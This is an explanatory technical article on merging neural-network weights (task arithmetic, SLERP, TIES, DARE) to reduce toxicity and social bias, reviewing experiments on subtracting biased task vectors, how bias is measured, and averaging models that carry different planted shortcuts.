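# Merging expert models to reduce harm and bias, and how flawed experts contaminate the result

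## What model merging does, and which harms and biases are meant

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. Crisostomi (2026) describes it in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* as requiring no additional training data and little or no optimisation. The merged model is the same size as each of the original models and takes the same amount of compute to run, whereas an ensemble runs several models side by side and combines their answers.

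Most people who merge models want to combine skills, such as programming and answering medical questions, in one model. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source library that can merge large language models on a laptop without a graphics processor, and people had already used it for thousands of merges by then. Many of the models they merge come from public collections such as Hugging Face, where users can download a model's weights without its training data. Merging may carry over a model's flaws along with its skills. It may also weaken those flaws, so researchers have tried using it to make models less harmful or less biased.

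### Base models, experts and adapters

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and each fine-tuned copy is called an expert model, or expert, even if it was fine-tuned on abusive comments.

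*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually changes each weight by only 0.002 or less. Continued pretraining on a large new body of text produces changes of around 0.03, a difference that matters for one of the merging methods below.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute than retraining every weight of a large model. It freezes the base weights and trains small matrices beside them. The change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an inner dimension of 8, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, against roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. These small matrices make up a LoRA adapter, which people often share without the base model. To add two experts' changes correctly, each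 B must be multiplied by its own A first. Adding the Bs and the As separately gives a different result, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also contains the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither expert.

### The task vector and the general formula

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the product of fine-tuning a name. The task vector τ is the expert's weights minus the base model's weights, taken number by number. It records what fine-tuning changed and nothing else. Most merging methods then fit one formula, with a merge weight w for each expert:

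merged weights = base weights + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + wₙτₙ

With a single expert and a merge weight of 1, the formula returns that expert. When the merge weights add up to 1, the base terms cancel and the result is a weighted average of the expert models. If every merge weight is 1, the formula adds each expert's changes at full strength. A negative merge weight subtracts an expert's changes, which is how Ilharco and colleagues made the language model GPT-2 produce less toxic text.

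Researchers commonly choose merge weights by testing candidates on held-out data, as Ilharco and colleagues did to choose their scaling. The choice of data matters because, if the held-out questions are all about mathematics, the search doesn't penalize a merge weight that lets a biased expert dominate.

Crisostomi argues that adding experts' weight changes combines their behaviours because, under standard assumptions, a task vector behaves like a gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights to reduce errors. After one step of plain gradient descent on a dataset, the task vector is that step, so adding two such vectors amounts to one training step on both datasets together. The likeness is only approximate for experts trained for a long time.

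### Why experts usually need a common base

The models must share an architecture because the formula adds weights that occupy the same position in each model, so every position must exist in all of them. They must also share a base because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Two networks trained from different random starting points will therefore have put similar functions in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated functions. Fine-tuning from one base avoids this because the units keep the places that pretraining gave them.

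The distance between two models' weights also affects how well they merge. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the plain average of two models. Its loss, the error that training reduces, exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². Here L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Experts trained from the same base model lie close together, so the possible excess is small. This gives some reassurance about ordinary performance but much less about safety, because the bound requires a smooth loss and a refusal rate counts yes-or-no outcomes.

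Some methods merge models that don't share a common base by reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging. Goddard and colleagues noted in 2024 that these methods were less widely adopted and less successful than merging from a common base.

### Linear merging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Linear merging applies the formula with no further steps. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) identified two ways in which it loses information. A weight may matter greatly to one expert and hardly at all to the others, so averaging shrinks the important change towards zero. Or two experts may push the same weight in opposite directions, so the changes cancel. These effects are a drawback when the goal is to combine skills, but anyone who hopes that merging will make a flaw fade is relying on them.

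SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc. One computes the angle Ω between the two weight vectors, picks a fraction α of the way from model A to model B, and takes

[sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] × A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] × B

A straight line between two points on a sphere cuts through the inside, so a linear average tends to be shorter than the vectors being averaged. SLERP avoids this shrinkage by following the arc. According to Song and Zheng, practitioners mostly apply it layer by layer. The angle Ω between experts with a common base is usually small, and as it approaches zero, SLERP's two factors approach the linear merging weights, 1 − α and α. The two methods should therefore give similar models. They performed similarly when Goddard and colleagues merged the medical model Meditron-7B with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. On one medical test, the linear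 merge answered 36.65% of questions correctly and the SLERP merge 36.91%.

TIES, from Yadav and colleagues, attacks the two kinds of interference in three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes by absolute size (their standard recipe keeps the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes of all experts. The sign of the sum wins.
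3. Merge. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the winning sign, then scale the result by a merge weight and add it to the base.

Song and Zheng call the second step majority voting, which is misleading because the total size of the changes determines the sign, not the number of experts. Suppose two experts change a weight by +0.1 each and a third changes it by −0.6. The sum is −0.4, so the negative sign is chosen and the merged model keeps the third expert's change in full. A single heavily trained expert can therefore override several experts with smaller changes, regardless of which are safe.

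Papers also differ on the third step of TIES. Yadav and colleagues divide by the number of experts that have the winning sign. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, divide by the total number of experts in their formula, which gives a weaker merge whenever an expert has the opposite sign. Two papers can therefore report results for "TIES" from merges of different strengths.

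DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced by Yu and colleagues, prepares task vectors for merging by another method. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. This keeps the total effect on each unit's input the same on average. In their experiments, experts kept their abilities after losing 90% or even 99% of their changes, but without rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% already did noticeable damage. DARE also fails on models with continued pretraining, because their changes are too large. Meditron had continued pretraining, which may partly explain why a merge using DARE and TIES together scored only 27.56% on the medical test above.

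DARE drops changes at random, without favouring useful ones over harmful ones, and its rescaling restores the average effect of both. The method itself therefore gives no reason to expect a biased expert to become less biased.

Whether the elaborate methods beat the simple one depends on when they were tested and on which models and tasks. In 2023 Yadav and colleagues found that TIES beat its strongest rival by an average of 2.3 percentage points on language tasks and 1.7 on vision tasks, using models that are small and old by today's standards. Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve public experts for each of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and tested them on sixteen benchmarks. Only plain addition of task vectors reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%. Their TIES merges hardly differed from the base model, but they used a scaling factor of 0.1 as well as dividing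 by the number of experts, which would tend to keep the merges close to it. *Souper-Model* (2025) also found simple averaging of well-chosen models more stable, while TIES and DARE caused severe losses in areas such as tool use. All of these comparisons measured ability, so they don't show how the methods rank on harm.

### An example with two weights

As an example, suppose a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 1.0). Fine-tuning it for safety gives the task vector (0.4, −0.1), and fine-tuning it on biased data gives (−0.2, 0.6). Adding each task vector to the base weights gives (1.4, 0.9) for the safety expert and (0.8, 1.6) for the biased expert.

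Linear merging with a merge weight of 0.5 for each expert gives 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 for the first weight and 1.0 − 0.05 + 0.3 = 1.25 for the second. TIES without trimming, at merge weight 1, keeps only the changes whose sign matches that of their sum. The changes to the first weight sum to +0.2, so TIES keeps only the safety expert's +0.4. The changes to the second sum to +0.5, so it keeps only the biased expert's +0.6.

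| Method | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety expert alone | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Biased expert alone | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear, merge weight 0.5 each | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| TIES, merge weight 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| TIES, dividing by all experts | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The TIES merge takes its first weight from the safety expert and its second from the biased expert, each at full strength. It drops the safety expert's −0.1 change, which might have held the bias in check. Trimming each task vector to its larger half would also drop that change and give the same result, (1.4, 1.6).

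DARE adds randomness to the merge. With p = 0.5 and linear merging at 0.5 each, the second weight is 0.9, 1.0, 1.5 or 1.6, with equal probability. The mean is 1.25, the same as for plain linear merging, but no single merge produces that value. In a real model with billions of weights, these random differences largely average out.

Two weights have no behaviour, so these numbers can't show how biased the merged model would be. A half-strength change might produce half the bias, nearly all of it, or none. Only tests on the merged model can show which, and the result depends on what the tests measure.

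### Four kinds of harm and how researchers measure them

The first kind is compliance with harmful requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. The tester sends the model a fixed list of these requests and has a person or another model judge each response. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests the model complies with, and the safe-response rate is the share that gets a response judged safe, usually a refusal. Neither rate shows whether the model also refuses harmless requests, and a model so damaged that it produces gibberish may score as very safe.

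Toxic text is a separate kind of harm. It includes insults, threats and slurs, which a model may produce without being asked. Ilharco and colleagues had their models generate 1,000 texts and scored them with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. They measured the percentage of texts labelled toxic and the average toxicity score. Both measures are affected by the classifier's mistakes and will miss harm in polite language.

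Stereotyped associations are links inside a model between a group and a trait or role, for example between women's names and housework. One common test, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), uses a model's vector representations of sentences. For each sentence about one of two groups, the tester subtracts its average similarity to one set of attributes (say, family) from its average similarity to another (say, careers). The score is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation over all the sentences. A score of zero means no difference in association. Other tests give a model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and count how often it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped one. A model with no bias either way would do so half the time.

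The fourth kind is unequal treatment by a classifier, which *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) measures in two ways. The demographic parity difference compares how often a classifier gives each label to members of two groups, and adds up the gaps over the labels. If it labels 60% of young authors' messages positive but only 50% of older authors', the gap is 0.1 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", and the score is 0.2. The true-positive-rate gap looks only at cases that truly have a given label and compares how often the classifier recognises them in each group. To combine the gaps for different labels into one number, Zaman and colleagues square them, average the squares and take the square root. Only this second measure concerns error rates. If young authors really do write more positive messages, a classifier that makes no errors will still show a demographic parity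 difference.

A model that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. A model can refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still sort job applications less accurately for one group. Another model can give those instructions in polite prose that no toxicity classifier would flag. There is little direct evidence from merging, but *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides some. It blended the chat models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back towards their base models in steps. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell towards the base models' level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed almost flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Someone who looked only at WMDP would have concluded that blending made no difference to safety.

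### Two opposed expectations

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that a blend of a chat model and its base is always at least as safe as the base alone. This assumes that a merged model's behaviour must lie between that of the models it combines, which the arithmetic of merging does not guarantee. Zaman and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that a merged model should score somewhere between the worst and best of its original models on any test. Yet they sometimes saw the merged model beat both originals at the main task, so its harmfulness might also fall outside their range.

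Within that range, Zaman and colleagues expect merging to remove flaws, because they think it preserves what the models share and tends to destroy what only one of them has learned. The averaging formula makes this plausible. With ten experts at equal merge weights, a change common to all ten enters at full size, while a change found in only one enters at a tenth of its size. If the experts are all competent and each is biased in its own way, the merged model should stay competent and the biases should shrink. By the same reasoning, a bias common to all of them should remain.

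The opposite expectation is that merging spreads flaws, so that one flawed expert is enough to contaminate the merged model. Hammoud and colleagues reported in 2024 that merging can transfer an expert's lack of safety along with its skill. This is plausible too, because people merge models to keep skills that only one expert has. They raise that expert's merge weight until the merged model shows the skill, or use TIES to protect the expert's large changes from cancellation, but neither step separates the skill from a flaw that came with it. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are typically close to perpendicular. If that holds for a safety expert and a flawed one, adding the safety expert's vector will cancel little of the flawed expert's. The flaw then weakens only to the extent that people lower the flawed expert's merge weight, which may also weaken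 the skill.

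## Subtracting the weight changes of a biased or toxic model

Because a negative merge weight subtracts an expert's changes, one way to remove a flaw is to make it worse first. One fine-tunes a copy of the base model on toxic or stereotyped text and subtracts a multiple of its task vector τ from the base:

edited weights = base weights − λτ

The number λ is called the scaling factor. In the earlier example with two weights, subtracting the biased expert's task vector (−0.2, 0.6) with λ = 1 moves the base model from (1.0, 1.0) to (1.2, 0.4).

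Subtraction is appealing partly because its training data is much easier to find. It needs only biased text, while many debiasing methods need text that people have written or edited by hand to be free of bias (Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi, 2024, *Bias Vector*).

The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that training on biased text moves the weights in a direction specific to the bias, rather than one that mostly reflects the text's topics or style. The second is that moving the weights the opposite way reduces the bias. The third is that the model's other abilities depend on other directions, since otherwise the subtraction will damage them.

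### Toxic text from GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues tried this in 2022 on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity scores, using only comments that scored above 0.8 out of 1. The fine-tuned copy produced toxic text 57% of the time. Subtracting its task vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Fluency fell only slightly, with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rising from 16.4 to 16.9.

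They also tried a random vector of the same size, which changed neither the toxic share nor the perplexity, so the task vector's effect depended on its direction and not just on how much it changed the weights. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments worse, reduced the toxic share to zero but ruined the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion.

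### Stereotypes in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

Stereotypes are harder to target than toxicity because a polite sentence can still express one. Shirafuji and colleagues worked with BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in missing words instead of writing text. Their training data came from StereoSet, a set of sentences with a blank and several possible words for it. Filling each blank with the stereotyped word gave them about 8,500 sentences on race, profession, gender and religion. They trained each model on these for 30 epochs (passes through the data), repeated everything with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

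With λ = 1, the average effect size on the SEAT association test fell by 0.177 across the three models. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, hardly changed.

| Model and test | Original | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SEAT (0 = no association) | 0.672 | 0.447 | 0.446 | 0.202 |
| BERT, GLUE (higher is better) | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.367 |
| ALBERT, SEAT | 0.675 | 0.534 | 0.311 | 0.201 |
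| ALBERT, GLUE | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.473 | 0.373 |
| RoBERTa, SEAT | 0.733 | 0.570 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| RoBERTa, GLUE | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.737 | 0.370 |

The GLUE result is weaker evidence than it looks. Shirafuji and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on each GLUE task before testing it, which could have repaired some of the damage caused by the editing.

The improvement also differed greatly between kinds of bias. On the six SEAT tests about gender, BERT's average only fell from 0.621 to 0.617, so almost all of its improvement came from the other tests. ALBERT improved much more on gender, from 0.623 to 0.394. INLP and SentDebias, two older methods that edit a model's sentence representations instead of its weights, did better on gender than subtraction at λ = 1 in all three models.

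### Comparison with another unlearning method

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared subtraction with partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU) on models that write text, using LLaMA-2 7B and three sizes of OPT. PCGU takes an ambiguous question, such as which of two people was the secretary, and computes how each weight would have to change to make either answer more likely. It then selects the groups of weights where these changes differ most between the two answers, and adjusts only those groups to make the stereotyped answer less likely.

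To obtain the weight changes to subtract, Dige and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 14,872 sentences from StereoSet and Civil Comments. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a paired-sentence test on which 50% is the ideal score. LLaMA-2 originally preferred the stereotyped sentence 66.7% of the time. Subtraction with λ = 0.6 lowered this to 58.8%, while PCGU lowered it to 61.3%. Perplexity rose from 8.79 to 8.89 with subtraction and to 10.80 with PCGU. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the score fell from 61.96% to 61.76% with subtraction and to 49.01% with PCGU.

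PCGU reduced bias more than subtraction on the two larger OPT models. On OPT 2.7B it brought the preference from 67.0% down to 56.5%, against 60.6% for subtraction, though again with a larger loss of ability. Subtraction's main advantage was therefore that it preserved more of the model's ability. Even that may be partly due to the data, because the two methods learned from different datasets, and Dige and colleagues suspect that PCGU's template questions were too uniform. They also seem to have chosen the settings for both methods using the same bias test whose scores they report, which probably makes both look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

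### Is the direction specific to the bias?

The comparison with a random vector in the GPT-2 experiment shows that the task vector's direction matters, but not that it is specific to toxicity. A model trained on hateful comments also learns the topics, vocabulary and format of online comments, so the task vector includes these along with the hatred.

The stereotype results suggest that the subtracted vector captures a fairly broad bias, not one specific kind. When Shirafuji and colleagues trained on the gender sentences alone, subtracting the resulting vector did not meaningfully reduce gender bias in BERT (0.621 to 0.623) or RoBERTa (0.940 to 0.942). The vector from all four kinds of sentence worked better against gender bias in every model. They suggest that the 996 gender sentences were too few, and that words like "she" and "he" were already so common in pretraining that more of them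 changed little. They also note that biases overlap, since a sentence about male engineers is about both gender and profession. Subtracting a gender vector and then a profession vector may therefore remove the same bias twice.

Dige and colleagues found that bias also fell for groups that they say the training text did not cover. For nationality, LLaMA-2's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 59.7% to exactly 50%. This doesn't show that the vector captured prejudice in general, because the training text included comments labelled as identity attacks, and some of these probably targeted nationalities. For disability, OPT 2.7B's preference for stereotyped sentences rose from 72.3% to 75.4%.

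Some of their sample outputs suggest a less welcome explanation, that subtraction can steer the model away from a topic altogether. Given the start of a sentence about the beliefs of Christian Identity, a racist movement, the original LLaMA-2 described the movement as violent and antisemitic, while the edited model wrote about Ford pickup trucks. That output contains no prejudice, but it's useless to anyone who wanted to know about the movement. This is only one example, and on most prompts Dige and colleagues judged the edited model's text to be coherent and less biased.

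### Does the opposite step remove the bias?

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect so, at least for small steps. Let B(θ) be the amount of bias in a model with weights θ. Then

B(θ − λτ) ≈ B(θ) − λ τ·∇B(θ) + ½λ² τᵀHτ

where ∇B is the slope of the bias score and H its curvature. If adding a little of τ raises the bias, the slope term guarantees that subtracting the same amount lowers it by about as much. The curvature term doesn't change sign with the direction, however, and it grows with the square of λ. For larger steps it can cancel the benefit, and the approximation itself eventually fails. Song and Zheng likewise warn that interactions between task vectors can produce behaviour that a linear model doesn't predict.

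Later experiments on toxicity show how much the outcome depends on the model. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) trained toxic copies of models on a hate speech dataset and subtracted the copies' task vectors. They had each edited model continue each ToxiGen prompt 25 times and recorded how often at least one continuation was toxic. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

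| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of its text | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 → 0.58 | 17.3 → 25.9 | 34.4% → 30.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 → 0.52 | 10.7 → 32.7 | 39.3% → 29.9% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.58 → 0.58 | 8.6 → 9.4 | 41.7% → 41.0% |

Subtraction had no effect on LLaMA-2's toxicity. Lu and colleagues tuned λ separately for each model, but they only allowed values that kept the text reasonably fluent, so a larger λ might have reduced toxicity while making the text worse. They were also promoting a rival method, which fine-tunes a model on text to which an ordinary GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability than a toxic GPT-2 does. By their calculation, this pushes the weights in roughly the direction −τ. At its stronger setting, the method halved LLaMA-2's toxicity probability to 0.29 but lowered its MMLU score to 36.3%.

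The largest test on stereotypes in generative models is Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*. It covers thirteen models from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, the newest of them from the Llama 3.2 series. They built a "bias-inverted" model, 2θ − θ_bias, which lies as far from the base as the biased copy does but on the other side. They then merged it with the base, giving it a weight α between 0.1 and 0.5. For linear merging this is the same method as before, because

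(1 − α)θ + α(2θ − θ_bias) = θ − α(θ_bias − θ) = θ − ατ

apart from a small rescaling of the inverted model. The detour through an inverted model makes it possible to use other merging methods as well.

Linear merging and SLERP modestly reduced bias on all three tests. TIES and two methods related to SLERP sometimes overcorrected and produced anti-stereotypical answers. This is a problem because the target stereotype score is zero, and a model that assumes every nurse is a man is biased in the opposite direction. Toxicity reduction can't overshoot in this way, since less toxicity is always better.

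### Do other abilities lie elsewhere?

Early results suggested that models mostly keep their other abilities after the subtraction. GPT-2 lost little fluency, and LLaMA-2 kept nearly all of its factual knowledge in the experiment by Dige and colleagues. The 2025 results are less encouraging. Falcon-7B lost about nine percentage points on MMLU, while its toxicity fell only slightly. Shirafuji and colleagues surveyed thirteen models and found that the merging methods that reduced bias most also reduced accuracy most, particularly in reading comprehension and in commonsense and causal reasoning.

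Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. If a toxic vector contained only toxicity, removing what it shared with harmless task vectors should make no difference. They trained toxic copies of LLaMA-2 7B and compared their task vectors with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on data such as physics books and general instructions. For each pair of weight matrices, they counted two directions, one from each vector, as shared if the squared cosine of the angle between them was above 0.85 (an angle of less than about 23 degrees). They removed the shared part from the toxic vector and subtracted only what was left.

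Plain subtraction lowered toxicity only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen and from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the average score on four tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting only the unique part worked much better. Toxicity fell to 32.1 and 5.9, and general ability fell only to 34.2 or 34.7, depending on the toxic vector. The decline in ability also slowed as the toxic vector was compared with more models. This is good evidence that a plain toxic vector contains a lot besides toxicity, some of which the model needs.

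The size of the improvement is less certain. Damirchi and colleagues trained their toxic copies on the same two benchmarks they used for testing, so the method may do less well on other kinds of toxic text. They also took figures for rival methods from an earlier paper. Still, if several unrelated experts from the same base are available, it seems sound to use them to clean a toxic vector before subtracting it.

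### Subtracting too much

In the *Bias Vector* results above, SEAT scores for BERT and ALBERT are lowest at λ = 100 because the models had stopped working. Even after fine-tuning, they were right about a third of the time on a GLUE task with three possible answers, which is no better than guessing. A model that can no longer tell sentences apart has no associations at all, including stereotyped ones. Shirafuji and colleagues had expected that increasing λ would first remove the bias and then reverse it. They saw this reversal on two of the individual tests, but at higher λ the scores drifted to zero as the models collapsed.

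Damage can start well before that. At λ = 10, all three models scored zero on CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, although RoBERTa still did well on most of the other tasks. An average across tasks can hide a loss like this.

A value of λ that is safe for one model may ruin another. With λ = 0.14, Lu and colleagues got a perplexity of 26 on OPT-6.7B, 73 on LLaMA-2 7B and 276 on Falcon-7B. Yet Dige and colleagues subtracted at λ = 0.6 from LLaMA-2 with almost no loss. These results are compatible because λ multiplies a vector whose length depends on how long and how hard the biased copy was trained, and because the two teams measured perplexity on different text. A value of λ from one paper is therefore a poor guide to what to use elsewhere.

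The most recent evidence on how much to subtract comes from image classifiers. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) subtracted task vectors that came from a different model than the one being edited, over 240 combinations. With λ = 1, accuracy fell by 35.2 percentage points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on two control tasks. Halving λ still lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 23.0 points, about two thirds as much, while the control tasks lost 1.0 and 1.7 points, roughly a quarter as much. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on the unwanted task and on the controls fell in parallel, so further subtraction only made the model worse. If language models behave similarly, it would be sensible to stop well short of the largest reduction in bias. Dige and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and chose a λ of 0.6.

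### Association tests and unfair treatment

Subtraction might lower a model's score on an association test without otherwise harming the model. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a lower score need not make the model fairer. They define a fair model as one that works equally well for users from different groups.

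Cabello and colleagues describe a thought experiment with four groups of people, from the north, east, south and west. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word, and southerners use "northern" this way. A classifier that detects negative messages will learn to associate "northern" with negativity, which looks like a bias against northerners. But northerners never use the word, so removing the association doesn't help them as users, and it makes the classifier worse at classifying southerners' messages. Debiasing a group's name helps that group's members only if they use the name more than other people do, or differently. They cite several studies in which people talk more about other groups than about their own, with reclaimed slurs as the main exception.

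They also checked thirteen language models, including versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Three tests measured how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with sixty occupations. To measure fairness, they compared how often a model's guess for a missing word matched the guesses of men and of women. The bias and fairness scores were not consistently related. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one association test but among the fairest at guessing missing words. The association tests also often gave conflicting results.

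This is a serious problem for *Bias Vector*, whose evidence of reduced bias comes entirely from an association test. A related criticism applies to CrowS-Pairs, the test that Dige and colleagues used. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) object that most debiasing research compares the probabilities a model gives to biased and unbiased text, and ignores the gap between this comparison and real use.

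The experiment compared thirteen different models, so it can't show what happens when someone reduces the associations inside one model, which is what subtraction does. Thirteen is also a small sample, and the experiment covered only gender. Equal service to users isn't the only thing that matters, either. If a model writes that women belong in the kitchen, it harms the people it describes, whoever is using it. Cabello and colleagues themselves still see a case for reducing associations, as a way to prevent stereotyped text and poor inferences.

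The survey of thirteen generative models partly answers the objection, because two of its three tests score text that the models write, and bias fell modestly on both with linear merging and SLERP. But it didn't test whether the models became fairer in tasks such as sorting job applications. The demographic parity difference and the true-positive-rate gap, computed for the edited model on the task itself, would be more relevant measures of that.

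## Averaging models that carry different biases

Averaging works with ordinary experts as long as their faults differ, whereas subtraction requires a model that someone has made biased on purpose. If one sentiment classifier is biased by age and another by gender, averaging their weights should produce a model that still classifies sentiment, and it may weaken both biases without anyone having to isolate either one first.

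### The hypothesis and its bound

Zaman and colleagues tested the expectation, introduced earlier, that averaging models keeps the knowledge they share and tends to destroy the rest. They treat knowledge as something a suitable test can detect. Ordinary movie reviews test for knowledge of sentiment, and reviews where only a certain trick gives the right answer test for knowledge of that trick. Two models share a piece of knowledge if both do well on its test.

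They state their bound on the merged model's scores as follows. Let Ψ(θ) be the score that a model with weights θ gets on some test. If no merge weight is negative and they add up to 1, then

lowest Ψ(θᵢ) ≤ Ψ(θ_merged) ≤ highest Ψ(θᵢ)

where the lowest and highest scores are those of the original models. This is a conjecture, for which they give no proof. If it's true, shared knowledge is safe, because two models that score 90% and 92% can only produce a merged model somewhere between the two.

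However, the bound does not imply that the merged model forgets anything. If one model scores 98% on the test for a trick and the other scores 50%, a merged model satisfies the bound whether it scores 97% or 51%. The claim that unshared knowledge fades therefore needs separate support. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) provides some theoretical support, mainly for ensembles. Models that rely on different irrelevant features make different errors when the data changes, so combining them reduces the impact of each feature. For weight averaging, most of the support comes from experiments.

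### Shortcuts planted in movie reviews

Zaman and colleagues began with shortcuts, rules that predict the label in the training data without requiring any understanding of the task. They added artificial words to short movie reviews and tried seven rules for how these words determine the label. Under the "single token" rule, for example, one artificial word makes a review negative and another makes it positive. Under "ordered pair", the label depends on which of the two words comes first. "Token in context" is like the single-token rule but requires a third artificial word in the same review.

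The part of the data that followed the rule was about a fifth the size of the rest. In the larger part, they inserted artificial words at random into a quarter of the reviews, so that the words didn't always predict the label. They then trained copies of BERT until each one got more than 95% of test reviews right when its rule determined their labels. A model that goes by the review's sentiment instead gets about half of these right.

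Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high as the weights moved step by step from those of a token-in-context model to those of an ordered-pair model, but both shortcuts disappeared around the middle. Two other models both learned the token-in-context rule, plus one further rule each. Their average kept the shared rule, with a small loss of accuracy, and mostly lost the others.

Averaging six models, each with one planted shortcut rule, reduced accuracy on every rule to around chance. The averaged model was also significantly more accurate on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all six datasets forgot only a few of the rules, so averaging removed these shortcuts better than pooling the data did.

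One of Zaman and colleagues' pairs shows a weakness in the definition of shared knowledge. Any review that follows the token-in-context rule also follows the single-token rule, so a model trained on either rule gets a perfect score on the token-in-context test. By the bound, every average of the two models should also be perfect. Instead, accuracy on the shortcut tests dropped for averages partway between them. Zaman and colleagues think one skill was replacing the other and the two almost never worked at the same time. Two models can evidently get the same score in different ways, and averaging may then damage both. The same could happen with bias, so equal scores on a bias test don't guarantee that the bias will survive averaging.

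To find out why averaging affects the two kinds of knowledge differently, they estimated how much each model's predictions depend on each weight, both for ordinary reviews and for its shortcut. They then measured the overlap between models, where 1 means that both depend on the same weights. In two pairs of models, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for ordinary reviews but 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts. This fits the hypothesis, but the lower overlap can hardly be the full explanation, because almost 0.7 is still large. The estimates also come from only 200 reviews.

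### The same pattern in images and memorised text

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, ran a similar experiment on image classifiers. They took a model trained on photographs in 100 classes and trained copies of it on the same photographs, adding, half the time, a small patch in one corner that gave away the class. For some copies the clue was the patch's colour, and for others it was a pattern of black and white noise. Each copy was right more than 98.5% of the time when its own clue was present.

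When Hess and colleagues averaged a colour copy with a noise copy, the merged model's ability to use either clue fell sharply as the other copy's merge weight increased. Averages of two colour copies could still use the colour clue, though this ability dipped slightly near equal weights if the copies had been trained independently. These results are good support for the hypothesis because they come from another team and a different type of model.

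Their results also contradict the bound. They trained some copies each starting from the last, instead of all from the same starting model. Averages of these copies reached 62.69% on photographs without patches, higher than either original.

All of these models are classifiers. Zaman and colleagues also tested how much GPT-2, which generates text, memorised its training articles. They fine-tuned each copy on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were common to all the copies. Their measure compares each article's probability under the original GPT-2 and under the fine-tuned copy. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning made no difference, and lower values mean more memorisation.

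| Model | Articles only one copy had seen | Articles all copies had seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy, on its own articles | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of two copies | 0.48–0.49 | 0.23 |
| Average of three | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 |

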